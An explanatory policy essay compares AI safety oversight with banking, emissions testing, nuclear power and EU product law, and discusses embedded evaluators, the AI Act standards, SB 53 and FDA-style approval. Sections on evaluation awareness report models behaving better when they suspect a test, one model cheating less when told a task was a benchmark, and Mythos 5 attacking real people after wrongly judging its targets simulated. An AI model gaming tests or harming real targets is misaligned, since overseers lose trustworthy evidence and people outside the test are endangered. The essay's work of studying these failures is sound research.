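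OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo Research to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

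Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on every request for more access, and Transluce says that this is not employee-like access. OpenAI provides computing power and space but pays no fee. Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI turned down. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because those models may include the most capable ones.

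OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seem free to talk to employees. Even those groups face limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Limits on talking to employees matter because an outsider often doesn't know which question to ask until an employee suggests it. At Boeing, for example, an engineer asked colleagues in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable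 to the failure of one sensor.

### What a bank examiner can do

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September, before Anthropic announced its terms. Gyges argued that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The October terms dealt with publication but gave METR no authority over the company.

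A bank examiner has a legal right to see the bank's records, and obstructing an examination is a crime. The bank can't remove the examiner, choose which weeks to open for inspection or delete a finding. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop them, fine the bank and remove its executives. The assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can do none of this. They see what the company agrees to show them, and the most they can do if it refuses is tell the public, which could embarrass a company that has advertised its openness but wouldn't stop a training run.

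Bank examiners also have more standards to check against, such as rules on how much capital a bank must hold. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, argues that AI lacks any comparable standard. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly, and that investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and competitors could learn from each other's methods. The redactions at Anthropic show how hard publishing will be when the most useful evidence is also commercially valuable.

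METR has more freedom to disclose its findings than a bank examiner, who must normally keep findings secret to avoid starting a run on the bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve had the power to force changes but had been slow to use it. Depositors, who might have moved their money earlier, learned about the warnings only after the bank collapsed.

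## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

Each feature that is said to set AI apart has a precedent in some older industry, though no industry has all of them. Sceptics often cite these features to argue that older industries have little to teach AI. There is no agreed way to measure a model's safety as regulators measure a bank's capital. One model has many uses, and models improve quickly and keep changing after release. A few companies build the best models, but anyone who has the files can copy one for almost nothing. The harm could also be worldwide and permanent. A model can also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and this less familiar difference may matter more.

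### Rules without a measure

France regulated boilers before anyone understood why they burst, and corrected the rule later, so a lack of scientific understanding is not a reason to have no rules. But the French engineers relied on a large safety margin for pressure, which they could measure with a gauge. There is no comparable unit for a model's ability to deceive people or help a poisoner, so a developer's promise of a tenfold margin would have no definite meaning.

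Nanoscience, which deals with materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a closer match. The danger of a tiny particle can depend on its size, shape and coating, so no single number captures it. In 2011 the European Commission chose size as a proxy, defining a substance as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in some dimension. Companies can use this definition to identify products that need a closer look, although particles slightly larger than 100 nanometres can also be harmful. Thresholds based on the computation used to train an AI model similarly identify models that need a closer look, but models just below the threshold can also be dangerous.

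### One tool, many uses

Microsoft identified genome editing and nanoscience as helpful comparisons for a general-purpose technology. The experts it consulted found it hard to set risk thresholds for either in the abstract, because the danger becomes clear only in a particular use.

American authorities regulate CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA, according to how it is used. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture decided that a mushroom edited to brown more slowly did not need its approval. In 2023 the FDA approved a treatment that edits the blood cells of people with sickle cell disease, but only after clinical trials, and it required the maker to follow patients for 15 years. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications to edit embryos in ways that their descendants would inherit. The EU also regulates titanium dioxide, a white pigment that can contain nanoparticles,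 according to its use. It banned the pigment from food in 2022 because its scientists could not rule out damage to DNA, but it still allows the nanoparticles in sunscreen, except in sprays that people might inhale.

Regulating products by their intended use suits much of AI. Regulators can review a model as a medical device when it is sold to read X-rays, and skip that review when the same model is sold to write advertisements. This approach works badly for abilities that are dangerous regardless of the intended use. A model supplies some of the skill that a CRISPR kit leaves to its user. A chatbot sold as a homework tutor may be able to provide as much information about toxins as one sold to a laboratory, and its users decide what to ask. Regulators would therefore have to test the model as well as each product built on it, which Microsoft also recommends.

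### Fast change, before and after release

Writing a safety rule can take a decade, but forecasts about AI can go out of date in months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, predicted that AI systems would become harder to oversee. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

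Bank stress tests come closest to solving this problem. Each year the Federal Reserve applies the same requirement to a new hypothetical recession, calculating how much capital each large bank would lose in it. For years it also kept the details of its models secret, partly so that banks could not tailor their loans to the test. An AI regulator could change its tests every year too, but it would still need something like capital to measure.

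Medical-device makers can get some later changes approved in advance, and carmakers have a similar arrangement for software. A 2020 UN rule requires carmakers to check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved, and to go back to the authorities if it does. Delivering an update is easier than knowing whether it helped. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million American cars and sent them a software update with stronger warnings for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Four months later regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued.

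### Few makers, free copies

The small number of AI developers makes the industry easier to regulate. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, so a regulator can know both companies well. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could gather the heads of all the American nuclear utilities in one room. Aviation is a closer match for AI than nuclear power is, because Boeing and Airbus compete for customers, as AI developers do, while most of the utilities did not.

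Copying weakens this advantage. A thief who steals a reactor design still needs uranium and years of construction, but one who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run it. Encryption software is the closest precedent. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad, although American law treated strong encryption as a weapon that needed an export licence. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which anyone overseas could scan. Companies obeyed the export rules and sold foreigners browsers with weaker encryption, but free copies of PGP kept circulating. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

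The encryption case applies to models with published or stolen weights. The developer cannot recall those copies, so any protection has to be in place before the weights get out. But if a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it or switch it off in an afternoon. That is far more control than a carmaker has over a car it has sold.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments restricted CFCs after they had already damaged the ozone layer worldwide, but biologists working with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, acted before any known harm. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked their colleagues to put off some of these experiments, in case an altered microbe escaped and spread. Two years later the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that required stronger containment for riskier work and, for some experiments, the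 use of bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. The agency relaxed the guidelines as the experiments went on without an outbreak.

Containment let biologists learn about the danger on a small scale first. AI developers try to do the same by testing models in isolated computer systems. But an AI agent can look for a way out, unlike a weakened bacterium, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another. The biologists' approach still makes sense for AI, but a record of experiments without incident is weaker evidence of safety if the isolation is unreliable.

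### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that met a standard only while being tested. In a standard emissions test, the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

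Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the gap in 2013 when they tested three diesel cars with portable instruments. The tests were for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that hoped to show how clean American diesels were. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen then recalled its cars for a supposed repair. To check the repair, California's regulators repeatedly ran one part of the standard test in the laboratory, and emissions rose as the test went on. In September 2015, with regulators threatening to withhold approval of its 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted what it had done. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

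The EU was already preparing a road test, which took effect for new models in September 2017. The car carries measuring instruments in ordinary traffic, so no two trips are alike. To give carmakers time to adapt, the EU at first let diesels emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre instead of 80. It later cut the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1, which allows only for instrument error. It also adopted a more realistic laboratory test. Since 2020 the European Commission has been able to check cars already on sale and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

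### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96 percent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 cheated, because a model can consider this and still act as it otherwise would have.

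A clean test result is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 runs. If every run counts, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3 percent of the time. But if it suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 runs show how it behaves without that suspicion. From those 40 alone, we could say with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 7 percent. The right figure is probably somewhere between, since how a model behaves when it suspects a test is still some evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't.

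Older models seem to have mentioned tests less often. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) reported rates between 12.7 and 36.3 percent for two Claude models from 2025. They used their own scenarios, so the difference from 96 percent does not measure a trend. Other developers' models also show awareness of tests. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

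The most important question is whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside Mythos 5.2 and found them in 43 percent of the transcripts from one of its audits, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes the company for saying little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

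One small experiment found a pattern like Volkswagen's. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

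*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a broader study from OpenAI, found the opposite. It compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its results in opposite directions. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it treats the test as a measure of persistence. The two findings may be compatible, since peralice's extra line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

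A model being tested can also endanger people outside the test if it mistakes real targets for simulated ones. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skill, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

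### How far the Volkswagen comparison goes

Engineers wrote the software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. Its only purpose was to lower emissions during a test, and it never mistook ordinary driving for one. Investigators could find the people responsible, and programmers could replace the code. An AI model, however, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and no single line of code produces the behaviour. Judging that it is being tested can make the model behave better or worse, and it can make this judgement during real work. Punishing a guilty company would therefore solve less of the problem in AI than it did with cars.

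The remedies carry over better. Souly and colleagues tried to make tests of AI models more like real use, much as a laboratory test of a car can be made more like driving on the road. They took records of AISI staff using a Claude coding assistant, reran the same tasks in a simulation, and asked models which version was the test. The best model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research still looked more like tests than real work did, partly because the opportunity is itself a clue, since a model seldom gets one in ordinary use.

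Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is AI's closest equivalent to a road test, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use. The comparison is weaker than a road test in two ways. First, a car produces exhaust on every mile, but most conversations give a model no chance to do anything terrible, so real use reveals common faults much sooner than rare ones. Second, the West Virginia researchers needed only to obtain some cars, but outsiders need a company's permission to read its records of real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release remain necessary but can no longer be the main safeguard. It favours releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring periodic reauthorisation.

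### Forty-three nuclear lessons

When writers discuss the largest risks of AI, they most often compare it to nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on this comparison and sorts them into four groups. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, then followed up their references. She kept those that were mainly about AI, drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory, and made recommendations.

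The first group of works covers the 1940s. In one of them, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the atomic bomb project despite its security, and concludes that AI developers should not count on a secret lead to give them time for safety work at the end. The second group is about rivalry between states, and includes a proposal that countries threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to seize a decisive lead in AI, in order to deter them. The third group is about international institutions to copy, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, though most of these works stress the agency's limits. The fourth group, on safety regulation within a country, is the most optimistic. One of its proposals would require developers to show that their risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear operators do.

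Critics of the nuclear analogy reply that a bomb is one kind of weapon, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can count fuel rods, but software is hard to find and easy to change. Some writers therefore propose tracking advanced chips as inspectors track uranium. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and tracking them does little once someone has released a model's weights.

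Hatz accepts these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, make radical proposals easier to discuss, and show people what to avoid. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activities, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to lock in American dominance. A country that led in AI could make the same mistake by proposing controls that its rivals see as a way to lock in its lead.

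Her argument is strongest for warnings. Her defence that analogies make people more imaginative is weaker, since a misleading analogy can do that too. Her rules for choosing works also favoured authors who had found the comparison useful, because someone who studied nuclear history and concluded that it held no lessons for AI would have had few recommendations to make.

### A test for borrowing a lesson

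Rules rest on assumptions whether or not they draw on precedents, but without precedents those assumptions are untested. That is the best reply to a sceptic who goes further and says that analogies are mostly decoration for rules people already wanted. For example, if a law requires AI companies to hire outside auditors, its drafters are assuming that the auditors will report what they find. In Gujarat, researchers tested that assumption on factories that chose and paid their own auditors, and found that it was false.

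This example also suggests that a lesson from another industry transfers to AI only if the mechanism that produced it is present there too. The products don't have to resemble each other. Anyone who wants to borrow a rule should first explain why it worked or failed in the original industry, then check whether the same cause is present in AI.

| Lesson | Mechanism | Is it present in AI? |
|---|---|---|
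| Auditors go easy on companies that choose and pay them | The auditor's income depends on pleasing the client | Yes, wherever a developer chooses and pays its evaluator |
| Measuring a product in ordinary use exposes cheating | Every mile produces exhaust that outsiders can measure | Partly, for common faults and only if outsiders can see real use |
| Competitors can improve the worst firm among them | One accident could close every reactor, and a regulator and an insurer backed the inspectors | Partly, since developers share a reputation but are rivals, and their voluntary promises have less behind them |
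| Regulators can relax the rules for old types of product | Decades of use reveal the faults of a stable design | Rarely, because new models replace old ones so quickly |

Of the four lessons, the one from factories in Gujarat transfers best to AI, even though those factories have almost nothing in common with an AI company. The lesson about relaxing the rules for medical devices transfers worst, although many of these devices now contain AI.

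The test depends on knowing the mechanism that made a rule work, and often nobody is sure what it was. Reactor safety improved after INPO was founded, for example, but the reason is uncertain. Mechanisms can also disappear. A rule that works because only a few companies can train a frontier model will need revising once many can. Anyone who borrows a rule should therefore write down which mechanism it relies on.

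## Which industries' models do today's AI standards follow?

The EU modeled its AI Act on its existing laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models works more like the rules for chemical plants, under which a company studies its own hazards and writes a plan. New laws in California and New York follow the same approach. Some researchers want a third approach, in which a regulator must approve a powerful model before release, as the FDA approves new drugs.

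### A hiring program under the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applicants' CVs. A company that sells such software will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and let people oversee it. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that these requirements are open-ended. For example, the data must have "appropriate statistical properties", but the company decides which properties matter.

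Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. The Commission then checks each one against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only a cited standard gives companies a legal presumption of compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it is then up to the authorities to disprove that presumption.

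The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and by October 2026 it had cited only one, EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as a standard for the company's quality management system, covering governance, documentation and control of the product over its life. Because the standard is management-based, the hiring company could follow it without learning whether its program ranks women below equally qualified men.

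A draft standard on risk management addresses that question more directly but also leaves the answer to the company. It requires the company to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management (CEN/CENELEC JTC21)*. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest, for example, that a consistent gap of 20 percent between groups' scores could trigger an investigation. Without a shared number, one company could investigate at 5 percent and another at 30. The Commission has been far more exact about HIV tests, specifying how many experiments to run, who should carry them out and what results a test must reach.

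The last step before sale is conformity assessment. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, follow a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The company checks its own quality system, checks its technical documents against the law, and confirms that it designed the program as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the program in an EU database. Authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the program before sale.

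For hiring software, the EU applies documentation requirements similar to those in medical-device law but doesn't require assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Their makers can assess their own systems only if they follow harmonised standards, and otherwise they need an outside assessment. If those standards are still missing when the rules take effect, these makers will face more scrutiny, while makers of hiring software will just have less guidance.

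### Why the standards were late

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. The committee's presentation in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) gives the next deadline as August 2026, while European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives August 2025. The committee missed the new deadline in either case, having finished only the quality-management standard by the summer of 2026.

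The committee blamed the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. The committee was also very large, with over 1,000 contributing experts in five working groups, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an AI standards group, adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice to write down.

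Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why the practice is missing. Standards usually depend on two laboratories getting the same result from the same test, but an AI model can give different answers to the same question. They would therefore require a measured property, such as the error rate, to stay within a stated range when a laboratory repeats the test under slightly different conditions. They also argue that no general standard can set an acceptable error rate, because a rate that is fine for filtering social-media posts could be deadly in diagnosing disease. They propose general standards for methods and separate standards setting limits for each industry. This is sensible, but it requires a second set of standards when the first is already late.

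Discrimination and privacy raise a further problem, because no experiment can show how much unfairness in hiring is acceptable, the way testing metal can justify a safety margin for a boiler wall. Pouget and Zuhdi found that members of the standards bodies felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to decide. Consumer and civil-rights groups agreed that elected politicians should decide, but the politicians had already delegated the decision by writing a law that depends on standards.

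In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) took exceptional measures to speed up their work on AI standards. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well, and to save any comments for the next version. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The first version may also be published with faults that people have already pointed out. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

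### More time, and an exemption

The EU responded to the delay by postponing its rules for high-risk AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. It moved the date for hiring software and other listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus cites the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities.

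The extra time may be just enough. iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a standards catalogue entry, lists the risk-management standard for publication on 30 March 2027. That would leave companies about eight months to adopt it, minus the time the Commission needs to review and cite it. A company that waits for the final text before designing its program will have trouble meeting the deadline.

When American regulators postponed exhaust limits in the 1970s, they left weaker limits in force, so carmakers had to keep improving their engines. The EU set no interim version of its high-risk rules. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to hiring software, but they do not require the tests and records that the AI Act will.

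The Omnibus also clarified an exemption for existing products. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can generally keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 would qualify, but an identical one first sold in January 2028 would not. A 1976 American law gave existing chemicals a similar advantage, and many stayed on the market untested for decades. AI companies revise their products much more often, so most exemptions should end sooner. But a company might delay a useful improvement to keep its exemption.

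Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU wasted its chance, making changes that were more cosmetic than real and only gained it time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People who want a stricter law can make a similar complaint about the delay, because it postponed the requirements without settling what companies must measure.

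### Machines and medical devices

Suppose a factory robot uses AI to stop its arm when someone comes near. Under the original AI Act, its maker would have had to meet both the AI rules and the machinery rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into a separate part of the Act, so most of the AI rules no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery gets its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the Act.

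Medical devices got what Mondaq calls a partial compromise. The maker of a program that reads X-rays still has to follow both the AI Act and medical device law. But by August 2027, the Commission must identify AI Act requirements that companies can skip because device law already gives at least as much protection. Manufacturers can also combine the quality systems that the two laws require. From July 2026 to January 2028, notified bodies that already assess devices may also assess their AI, under certain conditions. That period ends about six months before the AI rules for devices take effect, so these bodies will need a separate designation to continue.

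Both changes fit Bisconti and Galisai's argument that each industry should set its own limits. A machinery inspector probably knows more than a general AI expert about how close a robot arm can safely come to a worker. But the new machinery rules could end up weaker than the ones they replace. The Omnibus requires a consistent level of protection, but nobody can check whether the new rules provide it until the Commission has written them.

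### Plans that companies write for themselves

A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so the EU regulates the most capable ones separately. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk, and can show that it has done so by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

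A company that signs the EU's GPAI Code of Practice must write a safety framework, then apply it to new models. The framework covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of human control. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and promises to go ahead only if the model meets them. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, usually by the time of release, but doesn't have to wait for an answer. It must also name the people who oversee risk, own it, monitor it and provide assurance about it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this last duty with good practice in other dangerous industries. Boeing also had people with such duties, but its managers controlled those people's careers.

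California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "catastrophic" risks, where a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law.

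| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same developers |
| What must they write? | A safety framework and a report on each model | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model |
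| What must they publish? | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | Both, with some redactions | Both, with some redactions |
| How fast must they report a serious incident? | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| What is the largest fine? | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
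| When does it apply? | The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying law since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million in the EU but only $1 million for a single violation in California. California may rely more on publicity, since journalists and competitors can compare a company's behaviour with its published framework. The EU receives more detailed reports but keeps much of their content confidential.

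All three systems are management-based, so none sets a limit on how likely a model can be to help build a weapon. But they give governments information and a reason to ask questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

Signing the EU code does not give a company the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Given how long the hiring company has waited for its standards, one is probably years away.

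### A certificate and a federal laboratory

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, applies the same approach to any organisation that makes or uses AI. The organisation adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and effects on people, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects what it finds. It can then hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the standard. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

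An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages AI, and the standard sets no pass mark for a model. Two certified companies could sell chatbots that refuse 99 percent and 60 percent of requests for help with a crime, respectively. The Commission found that the standard's aims and definitions did not match the quality system that the AI Act requires, so European experts had to write EN 18286. The standard is mainly useful for a company that has no system for managing AI, or for a customer who wants to know that somebody is responsible.

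The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no power to regulate AI companies. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It gained access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, the first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In early 2026 it also began work on standards for AI agents, including how to secure and identify them.

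One of CAISI's published tests, from September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick to get around the safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Buyers can use such figures to compare products, but CAISI did not say whether 8 percent was low enough. CAISI is also tasked with promoting American AI, so it would help if laboratories elsewhere repeated its comparisons.

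NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, advises organisations to measure and manage their risks but leaves the measurements to them. It sets no limits on risk, and the federal tests available to American companies have no pass mark. A regulator would need both limits and a pass mark to approve models before release.

### The case for an FDA for AI

In 2017, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" that could keep the most dangerous ones off the market until their makers had shown they were safe. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed the idea for large AI models in *Safe before sale*, a December 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute. Their main argument is that required approval would shift the burden of proof to developers. Without it, a developer can release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, even though the developer has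 most of the evidence. The FDA requires a drug company to produce the evidence before it can sell a drug.

Stein and Dunlop also want the regulator to examine that evidence itself instead of leaving it to private assessors. Developers would pay compulsory fees to help fund this work, and reviews would continue after release. The PIP implant fraud, which a private assessor missed, supports the case for direct examination by the regulator, but the Boeing 737 MAX shows that a public regulator can also end up relying on the company's own staff.

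The AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of AI companies, gathered experts in 2023 and published *Lessons from the FDA for AI* the next year. The experts traced much of the FDA's power to its control over who can enter the market. To sell a drug, a company has to run trials it might otherwise skip, so the FDA's requirements produce knowledge as well as block bad drugs. European doctors, for example, learned from stent trials that the FDA had demanded. But the experts found AI much harder to define as a product. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to a hospital, and it isn't obvious which of them should seek approval.

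In *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (2024), Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that the FDA has put too much of its effort into approval before sale. A medical device that keeps learning can change after the FDA has reviewed it, so she wants the agency to shift towards monitoring products in use. Until it can do that well, she argues, lawsuits should fill part of the gap, because they deter careless companies and bring hidden evidence into court.

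Approval can block those lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device bars many claims under state law. If an AI law worked the same way, a developer could be protected from lawsuits over a danger that the review had missed. Congress could avoid this by stating that people can still sue after approval. Sharkey's argument is therefore compatible with some approval before release, but it is a strong reason not to rely on approval alone.

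### Objections and replies

A drug trial needs an endpoint, an outcome that shows whether the treatment worked. For a cancer drug, it might be the share of patients alive after five years. A general-purpose model writes poems, fixes software and answers medical questions, so no single outcome would show whether it works. Supporters of drug-style approval can reply that a regulator could test only a few dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them, and leave customers to judge how well the model does ordinary tasks. This would narrow the problem but not solve it, because those tests have no agreed pass mark either, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

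China has set a pass mark for chatbots. Companies there must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a chatbot to the public. Under technical requirements published in 2024, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should. Hundreds of services have registered, so approval before release is possible on a large scale. But many of the forbidden answers are political, and a regulator can check for those much more easily than it can check whether a model would help a skilled terrorist, so a government that requires a numerical pass mark may end up with one that measures the wrong risk.

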